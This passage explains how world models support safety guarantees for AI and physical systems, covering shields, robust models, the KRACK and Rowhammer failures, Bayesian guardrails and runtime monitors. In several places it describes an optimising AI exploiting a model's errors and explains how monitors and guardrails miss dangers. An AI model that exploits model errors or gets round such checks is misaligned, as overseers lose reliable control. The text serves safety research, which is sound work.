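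With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the lemma allows an error of 198, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 2% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap instead, as in the derivation above, and get a limit of

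$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is about 66 in this example. They also construct a two-state system that reaches the limit exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from changing how developers train models, since better analysis of the same errors will not help.

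### How many trials would prove a model accurate?

If a model predicts that the brakes always respond, every failure to respond is a visible fault. After $N$ trials without a fault, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below $3/N$. This is called the "rule of three", and it works because if the true fault rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no faults would be $(1-q)^N$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/N$.

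Showing that the fault rate is below 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million trials without a fault. At ten trials a second, that takes 35 days of continuous driving. A single fault raises the requirement to about 47 million trials.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those in which people will use the car, and the testers notice every fault. A month on dry roads doesn't provide 30 million independent trials of the brakes, because the weather and the brake pads hardly change from one moment to the next.

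The rule also applies to the self-driving car that covers a million miles without help. Dalrymple and colleagues say its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. Under ideal conditions, such a record gives only 63% confidence that the rate is that low. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as three per million miles.

Much more data is necessary when the model predicts a probability between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance that a pedestrian will cross. No single observation contradicts this prediction, so the rule of three does not apply. Engineers have to estimate the probability from how often people cross. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error of

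$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. At 95% confidence, a margin of 1 in 10 million would take about 180 trillion observations.

Engineers could also ignore the model and test whole drives. Showing that a 1,000-step drive fails less than once in 10,000 drives takes 30,000 drives without a failure, which is again 30 million steps. A world model therefore saves no testing if trials are the only evidence that it is accurate. It is more useful when its accuracy rests on well-established physics, or when engineers can use the same model to check many AIs.

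### Why a low average error is not enough

The step-error bound requires the limit $\varepsilon$ to hold in every state the AI can reach. A low average error on test data can hide a serious error in a few states.

A model of a delivery van might be perfect on asphalt but wrongly assume that gravel has the same grip. If only 1 in 10,000 test observations comes from gravel, the model's average error is at most 1 in 10,000. But an AI that uses the model to plan the fastest safe route may find a gravel shortcut. The model predicts that the van can take it at full speed, so the AI chooses it for every trip, and the model is wrong every time.

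A guarantee can rest on the world model's average error if the average is taken over the states and actions the AI encounters when it runs in the model. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that uses this average. But the average changes whenever the AI's behaviour changes, so data from careful human drivers cannot establish it for an AI that drives faster or takes other roads.

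Optimisation makes the problem worse, because an AI that searches for high scores tends to find behaviour that the model scores too highly. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as occurring when one way of behaving scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper compares it to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that policies based on a model of the economy can fail once people adapt to them.

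*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner for a robot arm inside a learned world model, then examined the cases in which the arm failed to move a cube. When the arm missed the cube, the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better planner cannot correct this error and might find more like it.

The researchers instead retrained the model on the planner's failures and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They don't establish when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again. The method also needs real failures to learn from, and failures with a car can do far more harm than failures with a cube.

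### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

A shield has the same weakness if the AI behind it gains by going right up to the limit. With 20 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the shield in the braking example permits speeds of up to about 11.9 m/s. At a speed of $v$, the vehicle can still stop in time if the real braking rate is at least

$$b = \frac{v^2}{2\,(20 - 0.5v)}.$$

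The table gives this figure for several speeds, along with the longest delay and the largest sensor error the vehicle can tolerate. Each column assumes the rest of the model is right.

| Speed | Weakest braking that still works | Longest delay that still works | Largest overestimate of the clear distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.7 s | 9.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.3 m/s² | 1.0 s | 5.0 m |
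| 11 m/s | 4.2 m/s² | 0.7 s | 2.4 m |
| 11.9 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0 m |

At 10 m/s, the guarantee holds even if the brakes are a third weaker than the model assumes. At the maximum permitted speed, it fails if they are any weaker than assumed. For example, if the brakes manage 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s.

Errors in different assumptions also use up the same safety margin. At 10 m/s, if the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the longest tolerable delay drops from 1.0 to 0.75 seconds.

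The step-error bound is useless for this kind of error. If the model predicts that the vehicle will stop after exactly 15 metres and it stops after 15.1, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap at all, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound on the failure probability is 100%. Yet the 10-centimetre error is harmless when the vehicle has 5 metres to spare. For quantities such as position and speed, engineers usually do better to ask how large the error can get before the guarantee fails.

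### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to build the shield around a deliberately pessimistic model. If the engineers assume braking of 4 m/s² instead of 5, the speed limit falls from 11.9 to 10.8 m/s. If they also add 20% to the delay and take 20% off the clear distance, it falls to 9.2 m/s, 23% below the original limit.

A margin protects only against errors smaller than itself, so whoever sets it has to know how wrong the model might be and which direction of error is dangerous. For example, brakes that are weaker than modeled are dangerous when there is an obstacle ahead, but brakes that are stronger than modeled can be dangerous when another car is following closely.

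### Proofs that cover a set of models

Engineers can also prove a result for many models at once. In an interval Markov decision process, each probability is a range, such as 1% to 3%, and the verifier uses the worst combination of values within the ranges. A robust Markov decision process also allows sets of probabilities that are not simple ranges. If the set always contains the true probabilities, the proof already covers model error, so engineers don't have to add anything for it.

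A proof over the whole range can give a much better result than the step-error bound, because harmless errors no longer count. For example, a delivery robot's model may be off by 5 percentage points about whether a lift arrives promptly. Over 100 trips, the step-error bound exceeds 99%, even if a late lift harms nobody. In that case, the proof over the whole range gives the same low risk of harm as before.

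Ammann's plan for the British programme aims to support models of this type. It calls for a framework that can represent both ordinary probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, the economist's term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on.

A robust shield keeps its guarantee under an uncertain model by being more cautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, even though it may be acceptable. An "optimistic" shield assumes the risk is 10% and allows the action, but loses the guarantee.

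More data narrows the ranges, but slowly. When the ranges are calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, making them ten times as narrow takes 100 times as much data. For a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, 1,000 observations of each action leave a margin of about 7 percentage points on every probability. Reducing that margin to 0.7 points takes 100,000 observations of each action.

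The confidence level matters as well. If a shield keeps the risk below one in a million "with 95% confidence", the procedure that produced it may use a set that misses the truth in up to 5% of cases, and nothing limits the risk in those cases. Raising the confidence level takes less data than improving precision. Going from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about four times as much data for the same margin.

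### Shorter horizons

Because model errors build up over time, engineers sometimes limit the number of steps a proof covers. Cutting this number from 1,000 to 100 reduces the bound in the first example from 9.5% to 1%. But a car that drives for 1,000 steps needs ten such guarantees in a row, and their bounds add up to about 10%.

A short prediction horizon helps more when it ends in a state that is safe whatever happens next. The braking vehicle needs at most 2.9 seconds to stop, so the shield only has to predict that far ahead, however long the trip is. Each new sensor reading replaces the old prediction, so position errors don't accumulate.

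Developers use a related method when they train AI inside a learned simulator. *WoVR* (2026), a paper on training robots this way, reports that errors early in a long simulated run can lead to a false success at the end. The researchers therefore start some runs near critical moments, such as points where the robot had been failing, so that the simulator has less to predict.

A shield with a short horizon can miss later dangers. Brorholt and colleagues measured this in two simulated tasks. In "crossroads", the AI chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in.

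| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads task, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than looking 6 steps ahead, but looking 100 steps ahead removed the danger completely. An engineer who tried only the shorter settings would not have known that a longer one would help. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead made the AI safer but reduced its reward.

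### Shields built from learned models

Most research on shields assumes that someone already knows the probabilities that matter for safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this assumption and acknowledges that it is strong. In 2026 several groups built shields from data instead.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated a range for each probability and built a shield for the worst case. They proved that, if the ranges contain the true values, every strategy the shield allows meets the safety limit. They then compared it with a shield that treats the best estimate of each probability as exact, using six simulated tasks, including PAC-MAN, and between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state.

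The shield based on best estimates often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the safety target with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met the target throughout. With little data they earned less, and in a version of PAC-MAN with slippery floors the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. As the data grew, their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

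The theorem is stronger evidence here than the experiments. Each safety measurement used 15 runs, and even 15 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 18%. The method also needs a lot of data. The safety model for PAC-MAN has 4,624 states, so sampling each available action 20,000 times in every state takes more than 92 million samples per action. The researchers could collect them because a simulator can start from any state, but nobody can put a real car into thousands of dangerous situations 20,000 times each.

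Galesloot and colleagues worked with fixed sets of past data, which is closer to what a company with driving records would have. Their shield helped most when data was scarce. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times in their version of PAC-MAN, with about 118,000 states. The average of the worst ten results with a shield was better than the average of all results without one.

Brorholt and colleagues let the AI learn the probabilities as it acted, and updated the shield every 1,000 runs. In the gravity task, the AI's final strategy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs without a shield. With the learned shield this fell to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities. But the AI earned a reward of 8.27 with the learned shield, less than half the 19.86 it earned with the shield given the true probabilities.

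Worst-case reasoning did not always make the AI safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the AI found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the ranges for that route became narrow. Other routes looked dangerous because their ranges were still wide, and the robust shield kept the AI on the mediocre route even if a safer one existed. The shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the AI hasn't tried enough.

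To get around this, Brorholt and colleagues let the AI choose a random action 5% of the time, whether or not the shield would allow it. This helped it find better routes in two of the five tasks, but it also means the shield does not fully protect the AI during training. Their default way of estimating the ranges adapts quickly but has no formal guarantee. The version with a guarantee needed more data and sometimes never became precise enough.

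Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address the case where only the sensors are uncertain. They assume that engineers know how the machine moves, and use labelled data to estimate a range for how often its perception system makes each mistake. The shield accounts for every true state that fits the readings so far. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds if the real error rates lie within the estimated ranges. That condition could easily fail for a network like TaxiNet, whose error rate was far higher in the dark than in bright light.

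All these methods also need an assumption about which outcomes are possible. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. assume that engineers have a complete list of these outcomes and lack only their probabilities. Hamel-De le Court et al. also tested a version that needs no list but assumes that every possible outcome has at least a certain minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 samples without a particular outcome rule it out with 95% confidence, but without a minimum, no number of samples is enough.

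## What happens when the world model leaves something out?

Robust shields can correct for wrong probabilities, but only for outcomes that the model already allows. A world model can also leave out a variable or a mechanism, meaning a way for things to change. A model of a car's brakes has a wrong number if it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the true figure is 4.5. It is missing a variable if braking depends on frost and the model doesn't include temperature. A model that treats parked vans as fixed objects is missing a mechanism, because a parked van can roll downhill.

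Ordinary use tends to expose a wrong number, because every stop gives a new measurement of the brakes. A missing variable may leave no trace in the data. Suppose that frost covers the road in a share $r$ of the test trials, and that the brakes fail with probability $q$ on frost and never otherwise. The chance of seeing no failures in $N$ trials is

$$(1 - rq)^N.$$

If all the tests take place in summer, $r$ is zero and this chance is 1 whatever $q$ is, so thirty million perfect trials would be no evidence about frost.

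Including a little frost in the tests puts only a weak limit on how often the brakes fail on frost. Let $r$ be the share of trials on frost and $q$ the failure rate on frost. If $r$ is one in a million, 30 million perfect trials show with 95% confidence that $rq$ is below 1 in 10 million, so $q$ is below 10%. In a cold region where half of all braking happens on frost, the brakes could still fail up to 5% of the time, which is 500,000 times the limit that the tests seemed to set. An attacker who can create the missing condition at will can raise its share to 100%.

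The step-error bound does not help here, because engineers cannot use summer data to bound the model's error on frost. The proof is conditional, so it stays valid when an assumption fails, but engineers can no longer apply it to a car on a frosty road.

### KRACK and the Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, the phone and router exchange four messages, called a handshake. Researchers published a security proof for the handshake in 2005, and WPA2's main encryption method had its own proof. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) nevertheless presented a way to read WPA2 traffic without knowing the password. Vanhoef had developed the attack, known as KRACK, with Frank Piessens.

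In the first two messages, the router and the phone swap random numbers. Each combines them with a shared secret, usually derived from the password, to calculate the same session key. After the router's third message, the phone installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The phone confirms this in the fourth message. If that message gets lost, the router sends the third one again.

To encrypt a packet $p$, the phone uses the key $k$ and a packet counter $n$ to generate a string of bits $s(k,n)$. It then sends $c = p \oplus s(k,n)$, where $\oplus$ means flipping each bit of $p$ wherever the string has a 1. The counter must never repeat under the same key. If two packets share a counter value, then

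$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

The key has dropped out, so anyone who can guess one packet can calculate the other.

The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the router sends the third one again. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter and makes its values repeat. The result was worse on some Android and Linux devices, which had erased the key from memory after first installing it and so installed a key made of zeros the second time.

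A key can also be reinstalled by accident, when radio noise destroys the fourth message. The user probably wouldn't notice, and researchers took more than a decade to find the flaw. Vanhoef found it when he was rereading some Wi-Fi code and wondered what would happen if one function ran twice.

KRACK violated none of the guarantees that the handshake proof established. It did not reveal the negotiated key or the password, and it did not let the attacker pose as the phone or the router during the handshake. Websites' own encryption, where properly set up, still protected traffic. But the attacker could read other traffic and, with two of WPA2's three encryption methods, could also forge packets.

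The encryption method guaranteed privacy on the assumption that the counter never repeats under one key. As Vanhoef put it, the combination "was not proven secure", because nobody had proved that the rest of the protocol satisfied that assumption.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof's model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter always goes up, which is not true of every device that follows the standard. It also treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, so the phone could never go back and repeat one.

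The first official repair also left out a mechanism. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the repair for the group key, which protects messages that the router broadcasts to all devices. They let a device install a new group key, then used messages from a power-saving sleep mode to make it reinstall the old one. These messages can carry keys, though few people would expect a sleep mode to matter for security.

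Cremers and colleagues built a much more detailed model, which includes repeated messages, sleep mode and an attacker who can exploit a repeated counter. Without repairs, the model reproduces the attacks. With two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, Cremers's team proved that the keys stay secret and that the phone and router correctly identify each other. A computer found most of the proofs in about two hours.

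The new proof also has gaps. It doesn't cover errors in particular devices, such as the Kr00k flaw, which made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. It also doesn't prove that a device can never reinstall a group key. The researchers list these limits, so the next investigator knows where to start.

### Rowhammer and the model of memory

Proofs about software usually include a simple model of memory. If a program writes to address $a$, every other address $b$ keeps its contents:

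$$\text{mem}'(b) = \text{mem}(b) \quad \text{for every } b \ne a.$$

A world model that assumes reading memory never changes it leaves out an effect called Rowhammer. Real memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and using one row over and over disturbs the charge in its neighbours. If a program does this quickly enough, even just by reading its own memory, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip before the next refresh.

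In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, Google researchers used the effect to take control of a Linux computer. They flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the computer's memory.

A verified kernel such as seL4 has no special protection against this. On vulnerable memory, a program in one partition could change data in another without the kernel ever executing a wrong instruction. The theorem about the code is still true, and its guarantees still hold when the same software runs on memory that keeps its contents. It still rules out the programming errors that attackers would otherwise look for. But on the vulnerable machine, the separation between programs can fail, and so can any other guarantee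 that depends on stored values.

Rowhammer is therefore a more serious problem for a proof than KRACK was, because it can make the proved property itself false on a real machine. The handshake properties that researchers had proved still held on real phones after KRACK, which broke a property that no proof had covered.

Repairs have been difficult here too. Newer memory chips check for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but in 2020 researchers got around this protection on many chips by hammering several rows at once. Another defence leaves an empty row between one program's memory and the next. In 2021 Google researchers flipped bits two rows away, so one empty row is not always enough.

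### Which assumptions researchers state

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and drones that combine software with physical parts. They looked through 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for guarantees and the conditions attached to them, using phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as clues. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions.

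The researchers developed 14 labels for the assumptions as they read, and one assumption could have several labels. They then sorted the labels into four categories.

| Category | What the assumptions are about | Share of 637 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, how accurate it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, human behaviour, faults and attacks, tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
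| Physical | Physics, starting conditions, limits of motors and brakes, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

Li and colleagues did not measure how often papers left a necessary assumption unstated, and nobody can calculate it from these shares. They infer from the small share for sensors and perception that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so. This is plausible, because nearly every such machine depends on its sensors. But the survey may have counted some assumptions about sensing under its broad label for simplifications in the model, which makes up 35.5% of the total. Authors may also have left out assumptions for lack of space. The survey excluded research on human interaction with such systems, which probably helps explain why assumptions about human behaviour were rare.

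Anyone measuring the true rate would need a complete list of what each guarantee depends on, and would have as much trouble making it as the original authors did. In 2016, an expert listing what the WPA2 proofs depended on would probably have left out the number of times a phone installs its key.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the sensor requirements their guarantees depend on, such as the maximum error or delay, and test how the results change as these limits vary. This would help with wrong numbers and with variables that engineers know about but forget to mention. It would not reveal a mechanism like Rowhammer before anyone had discovered it.

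### Allowing any behaviour within a set

Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic if it lists what might happen without predicting what will. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour this way. The braking vehicle from earlier takes up to 2.9 seconds to stop. If the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, nobody more than 8.7 metres from the vehicle's path can reach it before the vehicle stops. The guarantee holds whether a pedestrian is chasing a ball, running for a bus or drunk. The model can safely leave out these causes because their effects stay within the movements it allows.

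A rider on an electric scooter at 7 m/s covers about 20 metres in the same time, so the guarantee fails for a rider who starts 15 metres away. Engineers can raise the speed limit in the model to 7 m/s, but the shield would then have to allow for everyone within 20 metres, and the vehicle would hardly move on a busy street.

KRACK is a harder test for nondeterminism, which covers surprises only in the parts of the model that have it. A model can let an attacker block, delay and repeat messages in any way, as Cremers and colleagues' model does, but it would still miss the attack if the phone in the model had no way to install a key twice.

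A world model can cover Rowhammer by assuming that any bit may flip at any time, but then no program can rely on its memory and almost nothing is provable. A model that allows at most one flipped bit in each 64-bit word is more useful, because error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. However, researchers have since used Rowhammer to flip several bits in the same word, which violates that assumption.

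Li and colleagues add that fixed limits do not show how likely a failure is. A proof might cover all disturbances up to a certain size, but readers cannot work out the remaining risk unless they know how often larger ones occur.

### Sets of probability distributions

Sets of probability distributions, such as the ranges in robust shields, work well when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. But if every distribution in the set assigns zero probability to a skid on ice, a worst-case analysis over that set will also leave out the skid.

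To cover events that nobody has listed, the set needs a catch-all. Suppose that with probability at most $\eta$ something outside the model happens, with any consequences at all, and that otherwise the chance of harm is at most $p$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le (1-\eta)\,p + \eta.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1.01 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the catch-all. Someone has to estimate $\eta$ by judgement, because it can't be calculated from data that never included the missing event. Writing the estimate down at least lets others see how much of the guarantee depends on that judgement. If the system faces an attacker, $\eta$ could be close to 1.

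A more ambitious approach has an AI learn which theories of the world are plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that blocks an action when the risk of harm is too high. It starts with a list of theories and a prior weight for each, meaning how plausible the theory is before any data. As data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior weights $P(\tau \mid D)$. For a proposed action $x$, the guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest value of

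$$P(\tau \mid D) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

and uses that theory's risk of harm as the bound. The theory it picks is one that is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming.

Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross a bridge, and three theories fit what it has seen so far.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
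| The surface is slippery | 8% | 20% | 0.016 |
| A support is cracked | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The products add up to an average risk of 4.3%. A guardrail that applied a 5% limit to this average would let the robot cross. The cautious rule uses the cracked-support case, which gives a bound of 90%, and blocks the crossing.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data the true risk is no higher than this bound. If the data are independent samples from the true theory $\tau^*$, that theory eventually has the largest posterior weight. The theory $\tilde\tau$ then has no larger a weight than $\tau^*$, but its product of weight and risk of harm is at least as large, so its risk must be at least as high. The theorem gives no general figure for how much data is enough.

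It also requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. If the designers never thought of cracked supports, the weights of the other two theories rise to about 92% and 8%. The bound falls to 20% and the average to 2.6%, although the bridge is as dangerous as before. More data cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule updates a theory's weight by multiplying it, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

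Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, posterior weight moves to the theories closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how poorly a theory predicts the data. The theory that best predicts ordinary crossings may be badly wrong about a collapse. The guardrail would then put more and more weight on a theory that underestimates the danger.

Including the correct theory on the list isn't always enough, because the theorem also assumes that all the theories predict different data. If the robot has only watched empty bridges, the theory that a bridge is sound and the theory that its supports are cracked may predict the same observations, in which case the data never change their relative weights. The cautious rule may still block the crossing, but only if the designers gave the cracked-support theory enough weight at the start.

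Designers could make the list of theories enormous, for example by including every theory that a computer program can express. Dalrymple and colleagues say exact Bayesian reasoning over such a list usually takes more computation than any computer can do, and suggest training neural networks to approximate it. If the approximation gives the true theory almost no weight, the effect is nearly the same as leaving that theory out.

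### Making the surroundings fit the model

Engineers can also change the environment to match the model. A driverless metro runs behind walls and platform doors, so its model does not need to include pedestrians, cyclists or rolling vans. These barriers keep out anything large, even if no engineer foresaw what it would be or why it would end up on the track.

Limiting a system's operating domain with a wall excludes many dangers at once. Limiting it by rules is weaker, because a rule usually excludes one danger that somebody has already identified. For example, a car company could forbid driving below 5 °C, but only if it already knows that frost matters.

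The main repair for KRACK is a patch that stops a phone from resetting the counter of a key that is already installed, whatever message arrives. The phone itself then enforces the assumption that the encryption proof needs. Some routers can instead stop resending the third message, which protects unpatched phones from the main attack but may make connections less reliable. This router change blocks only one way of causing a reset, and the sleep-mode attack used another.

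Barriers depend on models of their own, as the empty rows in memory chips did. They also limit what a machine can do, since a metro cannot deliver parcels to people's doors. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the safety specification require the system to stay in conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. They also warn that powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself, so designers should expect conditions to change. An AI that invents new materials or runs a company works in a domain that is much harder to control than a walled-off railway.

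### Are explicit assumptions enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather rely on untested intuition. When assumptions are explicit, engineers can argue over a number or have a computer check that the assumptions don't contradict each other. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives the example of a guarantee that an operator can always withdraw an AI agent's permissions, which contradicts a rule that lets the agent remove every means of doing so.

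However, a model makes explicit only what people put into it. The 2005 WPA2 proof was public for twelve years before Vanhoef found the attack by reading code. The written model was more useful afterwards, when Cremers and colleagues could identify exactly which simplifications had hidden the problem. An explicit assumption can also be too broad to help anyone foresee a specific failure. "The hardware works as described" covers Rowhammer, but nobody could have learned from that assumption that reading one row of memory might change another.

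The reply also overlooks that a test on a real phone or memory chip includes every mechanism in the device, known or unknown, although it may never trigger the one that matters. A proof covers every case in its model but nothing outside it. Engineers with a proof therefore still need to test the real system, ideally with testers who have not seen the model and will try things its designers did not consider.

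## Can a system detect that its assumptions have failed in time to respond?

Tests before release cannot cover every condition a machine will meet, so engineers also check a proof's assumptions while the machine is running. An assumption monitor compares sensor readings with what the proof's model allows. If they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and a backup controller can take over. The monitor can detect the disagreement even if nobody foresaw its cause. For example, a phone that checked that its packet counter never went backwards under one key would have detected a KRACK attack years before anyone discovered the method.

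### Deriving a monitor from a proof

An engineer who writes such checks by hand may leave out an assumption that the proof needs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the checks from the verified model and proves that they are sufficient.

Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres. A controller reads the level $x$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and sets a flow $f$ of up to 1 litre per second in or out. In the model, the controller may choose any flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next reading. They proved that if the level starts between 0 and $m$, it stays in that range in every run of the model.

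The monitor looks at two successive readings, $x$ and $x^+$, taken $t$ seconds apart. The derivation starts from the question of whether any run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. A theorem prover simplifies this question as far as it can. The parts that it cannot settle in advance, because they depend on the actual readings, become the runtime test:

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

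Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller reads the level every second. At 95 litres it sets an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, so the next reading should be 95.5. If the reading is 95.8 instead, perhaps because a valve has stuck open, the test fails while the tank still has room for 4.2 litres. A monitor that only compared the level with the 100-litre limit would raise no alarm until the tank was already overflowing.

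A short proof shows that passing the test preserves safety. If a pair of readings passes, the model allows the step between them. If every pair so far has passed, the steps form a single run of the model, and the original proof covers every run of the model. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller chose the flows, so the controller can be an unverified AI. The runtime test also takes little computation, since the theorem prover has already done the difficult reasoning.

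ModelPlex uses three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect, much as a shield does. The model monitor checks the physical result afterwards and is the one that detects a wrong model. The prediction monitor checks, before each action, whether a limited error in the model could cause harm before the next reading. For example, if the real inflow might exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, at 99.5 litres the prediction monitor allows an inflow of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Someone has to supply the limit on the error, and Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

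According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors have the same role as those in the Simplex design, but come with a proof of correctness and check the physics as well as the commands.

### Noisy sensors and slow drift

No real sensor's readings will match the tank equation exactly, so the test above would raise alarms all the time. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) instead check whether any true values within the sensor's maximum error of the readings would fit the model.

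In one example, an aircraft measures the speed of another, which is assumed to fly at a constant 0.5 units, with a sensor error of up to 0.1. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 0.2 even if the speed hasn't changed. But a monitor that only compares successive readings misses slow drift. If the maximum error is $\Delta$, the true speed can drift by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ over $n$ steps without an alarm. With an error of 0.1, the drift can reach 2.0 after nine steps, which is four times the assumed speed.

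The monitor can fix this by keeping a range of possible true values and narrowing it with each reading. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.68. The first means the true speed is between 0.35 and 0.55, and the second means it is between 0.48 and 0.68. A constant speed must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.48 and 0.55. The third reading means the speed is at least 0.58, which is above that range, so the monitor raises an alarm even though no two successive readings differ by more than 0.13.

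Both versions assume that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit. If the sensor gets stuck at 0.5, every reading passes the test while the other aircraft speeds up. Mitsch and Platzer leave this fault to separate software that compares several sensors.

### The time left for recovery

When a test fails, the proof no longer applies, and the machine's safety depends on the backup controller. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the controller issued a bad command, the backup can replace it before it takes effect and keep the machine safe. If the physics deviated from the model, their theorem covers only a backup that steps in as the deviation begins. A monitor detects a deviation by its effects, so in practice the backup starts later than the theorem requires.

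The backup therefore needs some time in hand. Let $R$ be the set of states from which it can still bring the machine to safety under the conditions that now hold. If an assumption fails at time zero, detection takes $T_d$ seconds and switching takes $T_s$ seconds, then

$$\text{state at time } (T_d + T_s) \in R.$$

A state belongs to $R$ only if the backup can complete the recovery before any harm occurs. Engineers have to calculate $R$ without using the assumption that has just failed.

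The braking vehicle from earlier, with 20 metres of clear view and a delay of 0.5 seconds, shows how demanding this is. If ice halves its braking to 2.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes

$$0.5 \times 10 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 25 \text{ metres}.$$

That is 5 metres further than the vehicle can see. Solving $0.5v + v^2/5 = 20$ gives a safe speed on ice of about 8.8 m/s.

Suppose the monitor detects ice by comparing the braking the controller requested with the braking the vehicle achieved. The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when an obstacle comes into view 20 metres ahead. It brakes, and the monitor correctly reports ice. The report comes too late to help, because the vehicle is already braking as hard as the ice allows and still hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

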